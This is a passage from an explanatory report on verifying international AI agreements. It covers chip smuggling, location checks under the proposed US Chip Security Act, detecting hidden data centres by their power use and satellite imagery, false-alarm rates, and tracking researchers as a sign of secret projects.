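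Smuggling also adds to c, the cost of cheating, but not enough to deter a determined government. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At the price in the Lui order, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.5 billion from the manufacturer and between $5.3 billion and $7 billion from smugglers.

### Chips made in China

The evidence so far concerns chips that foreign companies made and sold. China also has its own chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend chips, and a state that wanted to hide a project would have good reason to use them. CNAS notes that TSMC made some of Huawei's chips, which would have left records in Taiwan. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the rest, and no foreign vendor records its output.

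Epoch AI's April 2026 figures combine domestic production with legal imports, so they give only an upper limit on what China made itself. Known allegations of smuggling equal about a quarter of the compute that China made or legally imported, which puts that compute at 1.1 million to 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US rules, account for about 220,000 of these H100-equivalents. Subtracting them leaves at most about 1 million for domestic production up to that date. The real number is probably well below that, because the remainder also includes other legally imported chips.

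If the true figure were 500,000 H100-equivalents and foreign governments could estimate it to within 20 per cent, they could be wrong by 100,000, as much as the unexplained remainder in the ledger above. This uncertainty would grow with Chinese production, even if every foreign manufacturer kept perfect records.

Counting ASML's most advanced machines would not help much, because SMIC makes its AI chips with an older type of lithography machine that China already has in large numbers. Outsiders could use sales of foreign memory and factory equipment to estimate roughly how many chips China could make, but the estimate would become less reliable as Chinese suppliers replace the foreign ones. A more exact count would need inspectors inside the factories who could see records of how many wafers went in and how many working chips came out. Inspectors can check a buyer's declaration of imported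 chips against the seller's records, but a state that wants to hide domestic chips may control the only records of their production.

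## Checking where chips are under the Chip Security Act

Smugglers have gotten past both paper records and warehouse inspections, so US lawmakers want better ways to check where chips are. Location verification is any technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require it for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. A House committee had approved it 42–0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 4 December the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, along with two bills restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.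 Eastland's sources said the chip bills had changed very little, but the final text was not yet public. The details below come from a version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), and the final wording may differ.

### What the bill requires

The US Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every data-centre AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". That means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names. The permitted mechanisms are:

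- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations, in which an American company, its subsidiary or another body the Secretary considers reliable confirms that it can account for all the chips;
- ping-based location signals, in which the chip answers a message from a server at a known place;
- any other method that, in the Secretary's judgement, shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

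Any one of these could be enough. The Secretary of Commerce chooses, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and can set different rules for different regions and companies. A buyer in Malaysia might have to answer pings while one in Norway only files attestations. The law's strictness would therefore depend heavily on the Commerce Department. Attestations require the most trust in company staff, and prosecutors have already charged Super Micro and Nvidia employees in smuggling cases.

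| Latest date after enactment | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes regulations |
| 1 year | Final rule; exported chips must have a mechanism |
| 2 years | First assessment of stronger mechanisms, repeated yearly for three years |
| 2 years after an assessment | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

If the bill became law in December 2026, exporters might not need any mechanism until December 2027, and the first stronger ones might not follow until December 2030. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, wants Commerce to act well before the deadlines.

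The June text is also weaker than the committee's March version on reporting. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of a destination of concern. Under the June text, the rule "may" include that duty. If Commerce left it out, a company that noticed its chips had stopped responding would have no duty under this rule to report it.

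The bill would bring little new money. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate mentions no extra staff to inspect sites.

### How a ping limits distance

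Satellite positioning might seem the obvious way to locate a chip, but cheats can forge GPS signals, and the signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The think tank IAPS, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, found methods that measure delay more promising. They work as follows:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
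2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which confirms which chip has replied. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server measures how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to go both ways:

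maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2

A 10 ms round trip by fibre puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, would need at least 19 ms to reply, and one in Shanghai would need more than 37 ms. A 10 ms reply rules out both. Radio signals travel faster through air, at about 300 km per ms, so a cautious monitor would extend the limit to 1,500 km, which is still short of Hainan.

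A cheating owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, and delay makes the chip seem farther away, which a smuggler would not want. Network equipment and indirect cable routes also delay replies from honest owners' chips. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur took 40 ms to answer over a congested line, its response time would not rule out Shanghai. The server can reduce such false alarms by sending many challenges and keeping the fastest reply.

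The method can confirm which region a chip is in, but not which building. Moving a chip 1 km farther away adds a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip, while an unexplained delay of 1 ms extends the possible distance by 100 km. Using several servers can narrow the area, since each server's measurement puts the chip within a circle and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a test of delay-based location over the internet, located its targets to within 100 km across much of the area it covered. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to a report quoted in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers about 3,200 square kilometres, twice the area of Greater London.

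### Keys, servers and silent chips

The check fails if a smuggler can extract the chip's secret key, because the smuggler could then put an ordinary computer near the landmark server and have it sign in the chip's name. Without the key, a smuggler who has moved a chip to Shanghai gains nothing by leaving a relay in Malaysia, because the challenge would still have to travel to Shanghai and back. Each chip also needs its own key, so that extracting one key does not compromise the other chips.

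Landmark servers have to be close to the chips, especially near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a 2 ms reply to a server in Hanoi could come from a chip in China. If the nearest server were in Singapore, about 2,200 km away, a reply from Hanoi would also be too slow to rule out the Chinese island of Hainan.

Owners must also be required to keep their chips responding to location checks. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the landmark server, and the chip would keep working because the bill does not require a kill switch. Monitors therefore have to treat a missing response as a warning sign, although honest owners' chips also break down or sit in storage. If 1 per cent of a million tracked chips stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, investigators would have 10,000 to look into, and a smuggler who took another 1,000 would add only a tenth to that number.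 A whole rack that stopped responding at once would be easier to notice.

Even so, pings could reveal diversion much sooner than current methods. With monthly pings and a month allowed for repairs, monitors would know within about two months that a rack had stopped responding, whereas the Shanghai rack took about a year to be discovered. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would also have failed the check, because an empty replica cannot sign a challenge. But an unanswered ping doesn't show where the chip has gone, so it raises the chance of timely detection only if investigators follow up quickly.

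### Whether the technology is ready

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could meet the requirements, recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

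Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology for verifying chips' locations was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses similar technology to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Developers have also demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports.

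Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. The tool estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. The company has not given a start date for the requirement or a penalty for refusing.

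This evidence suggests that country-level tracking is feasible when the owner cooperates. It may still be fair to call it "untested" against an owner who wants to defeat it, perhaps with a government's help. Voltgrid cites a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

### Inspections with advance notice

Commerce could avoid these technical questions by choosing on-site audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be random or at short notice, so a buyer would have time to hide evidence before the auditors arrived. The alleged staging in the Super Micro case supports this concern. Commerce could require surprise visits, since the bill doesn't forbid them.

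Unannounced audits could catch far more cheating than scheduled ones. Suppose a buyer lends its chips to a covert project for six months. An audit on the same date every year would miss the loan if the chips came back in time. Audits at random times would have a 39 per cent chance of catching it if they averaged one a year, and an 86 per cent chance if they averaged four. Both figures assume that auditors can tell a working server from a dummy.

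### China's objections to tracked chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its products had any. Days later a White House official, Michael Kratsios, confirmed that the US government was discussing software or physical changes to chips to track their location better, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

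Supporters of the bill reply that it would not create a backdoor. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that it explicitly forbids kill switches. That overstates the June text, which only rules out reading the act as an order to require them. Commerce would keep its other enforcement powers, and the text does not clearly prevent it from using them to seek a kill switch.

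Beijing would have reason to object even if the bill banned kill switches outright. Whoever receives the replies learns roughly where a country's chips are and when they are online, which could help an enemy find data centres in wartime. Chinese engineers would also have to trust software from an American company that is subject to American law. These fears might push Chinese buyers towards domestic chips, which the US could not track.

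### Rewards for reporting smugglers

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people to report smuggling. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House, but it was not among the three chip bills that Eastland reported as cleared for the defence bill. Informants whose original information leads to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawfully reporting violations.

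Large smuggling schemes involve many people, including brokers, packers and warehouse staff. If 20 people know about a scheme and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will. If rewards raised each person's chance to 5 per cent, the overall chance would rise to 64 per cent. The bill would do less against a covert state project, because rewards come from fines, which the United States cannot easily collect from a foreign government, and American employment law cannot protect an engineer in China.

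### From an export check to a treaty check

The Chip Security Act would serve American export rules, and the United States would choose the methods. Commerce could keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants that register to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. But the June text excludes chips inside the United States, and China would be unlikely to accept a treaty that left them out. Both governments would also need to trust the keys, servers and software used for the checks. Each might run its own landmark servers near the data centres the other has reported under the agreement.

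An export check only needs to show that a chip is outside China, but a treaty check would need to show that a chip inside China is at a declared site. Because pings are accurate to 32 km at best, an owner could move a chip across a city to a hidden data centre and still pass every ping. Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips at each declared site, and pings could reveal longer moves between visits. Location also does not show who is using a chip or for what.

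Many existing chips would fall outside the system. The bill's requirement applies when a company exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already smuggled into China. Fleet Intelligence works on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 demonstration suggests that new software could extend the check to some older chips, but owners of smuggled chips have no reason to install it.

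Chinese-made chips would be even harder to track. US law cannot make Huawei build a secure key into its processors, so a treaty would need China's agreement. Other governments would also need proof that China had not kept copies of the keys, because China could use a copy to answer a location check in place of a chip that was somewhere else. Growing sales of untracked foreign chips could also weaken the American rule. Under the June text, the Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and if other export powers had failed to deal with a large enough supply of such chips.

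## Finding data centres by their power and heat

A state may own chips that no seller has on record and no landmark server can ping. Those chips still need electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so a large hidden data centre needs a power supply and a cooling plant that outsiders might notice. Whether they do depends mainly on the size of the site.

### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The server that holds it also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking parts, and a data centre needs further equipment to connect and manage its servers. The power that all this computing equipment needs is the site's IT power. Cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply add to it, and the sum is the total facility power. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of AI data centres, uses two formulas:

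IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical PUE of about 1.3.

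Globaïa's website, which presents Epoch AI's data, lists 12,963 H100s and 19 megawatts (MW) of IT power at a Microsoft site in San Antonio. That is about 1.47 kilowatts (kW) per chip, slightly more than twice what the chip itself draws. With a PUE of 1.3, each H100 adds about 1.9 kW to the site's total power use.

Newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the data centre of that name in Memphis, Tennessee, had 946 MW of IT power in mid-2026 for Nvidia B200 and B300 chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. Chinese chips need much more power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's Ascend chips at 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kW each. The table applies these ratios to sites of three sizes.

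| H100-equivalents | H100 chips alone | Whole site, H100s | Whole site, B200s and B300s | Whole site, Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 19 MW | 11 MW | 27 MW |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 191 MW | 111 MW | 273 MW |
| 500,000 | 350 MW | 953 MW | 553 MW | 1,364 MW |

A site with 500,000 H100s needs as much electricity as a large city, based on Epoch AI's rule that 1,000 MW serves about a million American homes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of current Nvidia chips needs no more than an ordinary factory might use.

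Power gives only a rough estimate of computing capacity unless the monitor also knows which chips are inside. With 100 MW of IT power, a data centre could run B200s and B300s equivalent to about 118,000 H100s, or Ascend chips equivalent to 48,000. At Alibaba's Zhangbei site, which Epoch AI believes uses Nvidia's weaker H20, the same power would support the equivalent of only 19,000. Replacing old chips can also increase computing capacity much faster than power demand. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that a site in Nebraska will grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by 2028, while its IT power rises only from 237 to 395 MW. An agreement that limited data centres by power alone would therefore allow more computing every year.

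### What a large site looks like from above

Construction is usually the first thing to show. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers ten metres on the ground, enough to reveal cleared land and new roofs. Analysts then buy sharper images to identify the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* advises using pixels of 50 centimetres or less. The main features are:

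- cooling plant, which appears as rows of boxes or towers with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof;
- backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in neat rows along the building and have no fans;
- a substation, where high-voltage lines meet transformers in an open yard, although in China a plain building often covers it;
- gas turbines with round exhaust stacks, if the site generates its own electricity.

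Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, generators and a substation together, because a warehouse or factory may have one of these but rarely has all three. A building the size of a data centre with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

Small visual clues can show whether a finished site is running. At Horinger, analysts saw coloured smears over some cooling fans. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan appears as a coloured blur. They also saw water vapour above the cooling towers. At Zhangbei in December 2025, snow lay in the openings of some fans. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted it, so those units were probably off.

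Thermal images could provide more direct evidence, since a site drawing 130 MW gives off about 130 MW of heat. Steelworks and cement plants are hot too, so heat alone doesn't prove that a site is a data centre. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details as small as 3.5 metres in the infrared. The Federation of American Scientists expects data halls, chillers and substations to show up at that resolution, but presents this as a subject for future research, not a tested method.

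A site that burns gas to make its own electricity avoids a large grid connection but gives off more heat. If its turbines convert 35 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, generating 130 MW takes about 370 MW of gas, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. That is more than 800,000 cubic metres of gas a day, so the site needs a pipeline.

### Estimating the size of a site

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. Its analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure the fans. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model that Epoch AI built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They multiply that figure by the number of units to get the site's cooling capacity, and subtract a small amount for heat from other equipment to get the IT power.

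One building at the Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow in a permit document.

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI calculates that 80 per cent of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it estimates 100 MW, the true figure is usually between 71 and 140 MW. In checks against other evidence, the cooling model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. The model is probably less accurate than this suggests, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data.

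Mistaking the type of equipment can cause much larger errors, even when the owner isn't trying to mislead anyone. The analysts first estimated an unrealistic 1,500 MW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips.

Colossus 2 shows how the evidence builds up over time. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which many sources still call xAI.

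| Date | Evidence from images | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 0 MW |
| September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW; gas turbines only partly connected | 0 MW |
| October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | A large new cooling array running, another half built | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW and turbines for about 900 MW | 946 MW |

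The 946 MW figure came mainly from the company's own stock market filing, which described successive blocks of servers that add up to at least 830 MW. Epoch AI multiplied that total by 1.14. The estimates from cooling and turbines were close, at 10 and 5 per cent lower, but they were not blind estimates because the analysts already had the owner's figure.

Epoch AI still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 27 November 2026, but three days later it gave 1,246 MW, almost a third more. The site may simply have grown, but a monitor relying on the earlier figure would still have underestimated the power of one of the most closely watched data centres in the world.

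The speed of construction matters more for deterrence. Less than eight months passed between the first land clearing and the estimated start of operations at a cluster equivalent to 278,000 H100s. Monitors who checked the area every month would have had about seven chances to notice the site before it could do any work. They would have had fewer if the owner had put all the equipment in existing buildings.

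### How much of the world public researchers can see

Public tracking of data centres has expanded quickly. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 the estimated share had risen to 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database now lists 99 sites with a combined 15,700 MW of IT power.

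Most of the missing compute is probably not secret. Epoch AI prioritises sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it says that data centres below 100 MW are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount. But its search method would be of limited use against a covert project, because it starts from company announcements, news reports, existing databases and social media, then turns to satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned the county and recognised buildings like those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. They would have had no reason to look there without the news report. The Federation of American Scientists considers visible-light images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

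Coverage of China is much thinner. Globaïa's *The Build-out* reports that three of the 86 sites in the September 2026 database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China has about 10 per cent of the AI compute deployed since 2022. Epoch AI has published figures for Horinger, Zhangbei and a site in Ulanqab that ByteDance may use. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the Ulanqab site at 123,000 H100-equivalents, and the three sites together hold about 236,000. Epoch AI's smuggling study implied that China had roughly 2 million at the end of 2025, so these sites account for less than 12 per cent of the country's compute.

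A government could afford a much more thorough search. Commercial satellite images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so photographing all of China once would cost around $144 million at that price, and the major powers have their own satellites. Deciding which of the many industrial buildings in the images to examine more closely would be harder.

### Electricity records and Malaysia's disclosure plan

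Utilities know which customers have large connections and how much power they use. Memphis's utility published a labelled satellite image of Colossus 1, the older sister site of Colossus 2, that showed one substation with a capacity of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. Later images showed a third substation about the size of the planned one, so an analyst could infer that it also supplied about 150 MW. The utility's statements supported this.

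Permits can provide further evidence. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the number and power of these generators. The authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Outsiders caught this breach from the air, but they already knew where the site was, and the limit was public. Monitors of a covert project would lack both advantages.

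Grid records also leave out electricity that never passes through the grid. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that Colossus 2 has no grid power, unlike Colossus 1, and has about 1,300 MW of its own generating capacity, mostly gas and batteries. Foreign monitors in China could not count on seeing utility records or permits unless an agreement gave them access.

Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how much power they use and how many GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) they import. These figures would be more useful together than separately. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 H100s at one site, which would need about 191 MW at full load. Epoch AI says that data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so the site's meter should show between 114 and 152 MW. If it showed 50 MW, many of the chips would probably be idle or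 somewhere else. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have drawn no power.

This check would catch only large diversions. If an owner secretly sold a fifth of the chips, the site would still use between 91 and 122 MW on average, which overlaps with the range expected if no chips had been sold. A regulator would also need to get the electricity figure from the utility, because an owner hiding chip sales could also misreport power use. For the largest sites, outsiders could compare the disclosures with satellite estimates, such as the 473 MW that Epoch AI gives for a data centre in Johor Bahru.

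### The case for tracking chips instead

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitors should concentrate on chips. They wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Their main concern is distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model. Each site trains a copy on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly exchange the resulting adjustments to keep the copies in sync. Google had already trained a version of its Gemini model across several data centres. Researchers have since found ways to exchange adjustments less often, so the sites can use slower connections.

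A state could therefore replace one data centre of 100,000 H100s with 20 sites of 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each site would need about 6 MW, comparable to 5,500 American homes. Including the overheads used above raises this to 9.5 MW. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW of capacity, according to a 2023 estimate, so a small covert site would not stand out. Scher and Thiergart argue that a determined state could easily afford to split up the work, even if this made training 30 per cent more expensive. More efficient chips would make each site harder to find over time.

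They also argue that monitoring data centres is too broad an approach. In 2024, more than 80 per cent of the industry's power went to work other than AI, and some data centres house classified government networks that no state would willingly open to foreign inspectors. Chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, and fewer than 20 factories made the advanced ones.

The evidence on smuggling weakens this case. Monitors have already lost track of many Nvidia chips and cannot independently count Huawei's. Power monitoring works better for Huawei's chips because, at the ratios above, Ascend chips need about two and a half times as much electricity as current Nvidia chips for the same computing power. A state that used domestic chips to avoid a chip ledger would have to build a larger power supply.

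Splitting up a project also gives monitors more places to find it. If they had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each of 20 sites, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. The true figure would probably be lower, since a method that hides one site may hide the others. Finding one site would remove only a twentieth of the project's compute, unless the monitors could follow its suppliers or staff to the other sites.

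How much distributed training helps a cheating state depends on how much compute its covert project needs. Matching the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Colossus 2 had in June 2026 would take more than 220 sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents, each with its own staff, power and network links. But a state might only want to reach a fixed level of ability that the agreement forbids. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 11,000 in two years, and two or three small sites would be enough. Power monitoring is therefore much better at preventing a state from secretly keeping up with the largest developers than from crossing a fixed line several years later.

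Satellite images have a clearer use at declared sites. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that visible-light images cannot show chips, but finds the images useful for checking owners' claims about construction. For example, in April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

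Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat hidden data centres as a separate problem that monitors must solve even if they can fully check the declared ones. To detect hidden sites, they rely mainly on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images as a less robust supplement.

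### Why most alarms would be false

A search for covert sites has to examine many innocent buildings. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings with enough space and power to be AI data centres, and 5 of them are covert sites. A sensor, such as a thermal satellite or a program that scans images, flags 90 per cent of the covert sites and 5 per cent of the other buildings.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
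|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sites | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Innocent buildings | 99.75 | 1,895.25 | 1,995 |
| All buildings | 104.25 | 1,895.75 | 2,000 |

Only 4.5 of about 104 alarms, or 4 per cent, would be real. Innocent buildings outnumber covert sites by 399 to 1, so even this fairly accurate sensor would produce far more false alarms than true ones. To make half the alarms real, the monitors would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

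A government also couldn't tell from the number of alarms whether the country was cheating. Even if the country had no covert sites, the sensor would raise about 100 alarms, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 10. Accusations based on this evidence would be wrong 96 per cent of the time.

The same alarms would help inspectors choose which buildings to visit. Suppose an agreement allowed 20 inspections a year. Inspectors choosing at random from all 2,000 buildings would have about a 5 per cent chance of visiting at least one covert site. Choosing only from the 104 buildings with alarms would raise that chance to about 60 per cent.

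A different kind of sensor could shorten the list further. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's, both sensors would flag about 9 buildings, 4 of them covert. In practice the mistakes would often coincide. A steelworks has a large substation and gives off a lot of heat, so searches for power lines and for hot roofs could both flag it.

Even a correct alarm would not prove a violation, because an agreement might permit large data centres that did other work, and only someone inside could tell the difference. The monitored state might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, so the monitors would not have to prove from pictures what the building contained.

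## Tracking researchers as a sign of a hidden project

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin about the urgent need for a Soviet one, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb. A hidden AI project would also need skilled people, so monitors could look for missing researchers as well as for chips and buildings.

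### What the silence of 1942 showed

Flyorov knew the subject well enough to find the silence strange. Scientists had discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms can split, a process called fission, and many laboratories had rushed to publish on it. He had made one of the later discoveries about fission himself, in 1940. Physicists were unlikely to have lost interest so suddenly, so secrecy was the obvious explanation.

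Yet the American silence began before the United States had decided to pursue a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how physicists imposed it on themselves. In April 1940 a government committee on uranium left any censorship to the scientists. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee was holding back the sensitive ones. President Roosevelt did not approve exploring a bomb until October 1941, according to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*. Anyone who inferred an American bomb project from the journals in late 1940 would have been about a year early.

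Flyorov's reasoning worked less well for Germany. He told Stalin that the Germans must be working on a bomb too, according to a profile by the Linda Hall Library, an American science library. German scientists had stopped publishing on anything of military interest when the war began, and they did research fission, but Germany essentially decided not to build a bomb. Soviet fission research had largely stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work. A foreign reader of Soviet journals could have mistaken that halt for a secret project.

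How strongly silence suggests a hidden project depends on how often researchers stop publishing for other reasons. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden project, and that such a project would certainly stop publishing. If only 5 per cent of lawful research groups stop publishing, silence should raise the government's estimate to 51 per cent. If half of them do, it should raise the estimate to less than 10 per cent.

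### Signs that AI researchers would leave

A state that gathered AI researchers for a covert project might leave several signs, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where monitors might see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Publications stop | Journals, conference papers | Company secrecy, promotion to management |
| A group changes employer together | Employers listed on papers, social media | A new company or a takeover |
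| Unusual recruitment | Job advertisements | A new product |
| Travel limits | Absence from foreign conferences | National policy for the whole industry |
| Security clearances | Job advertisements | Ordinary military work |

Developers' own papers provide a starting list of people to follow. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The developers define contributors differently, and their lists probably omit many people, such as data centre staff. The lists also don't show where the people who worked on a model are now. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a company's account of its staff against publications and social media, and testing whether people know what their supposed jobs require.

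Some specialists would be easier to track because there are few of them. A state that wanted to defeat security features in chips would probably need experts in hardware security. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200.

Old publications can also reveal who could run a secret project. Two RAND analysts reconstructed much of the early Soviet nuclear work from Soviet journals in the Library of Congress, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*.

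Commercial secrecy now makes silence a much weaker sign. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 named its contributors but withheld the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Companies doing lawful work have good reason to hide such details from competitors. Looking for whole teams that go silent doesn't solve the problem, because a single instruction from an employer could stop a whole team from publishing. If ten colleagues each had an independent 10 per cent chance of ceasing to publish in a given year, all ten would do so by coincidence only once in ten billion cases, but that calculation doesn't apply when they follow the same employer's instruction.

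### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

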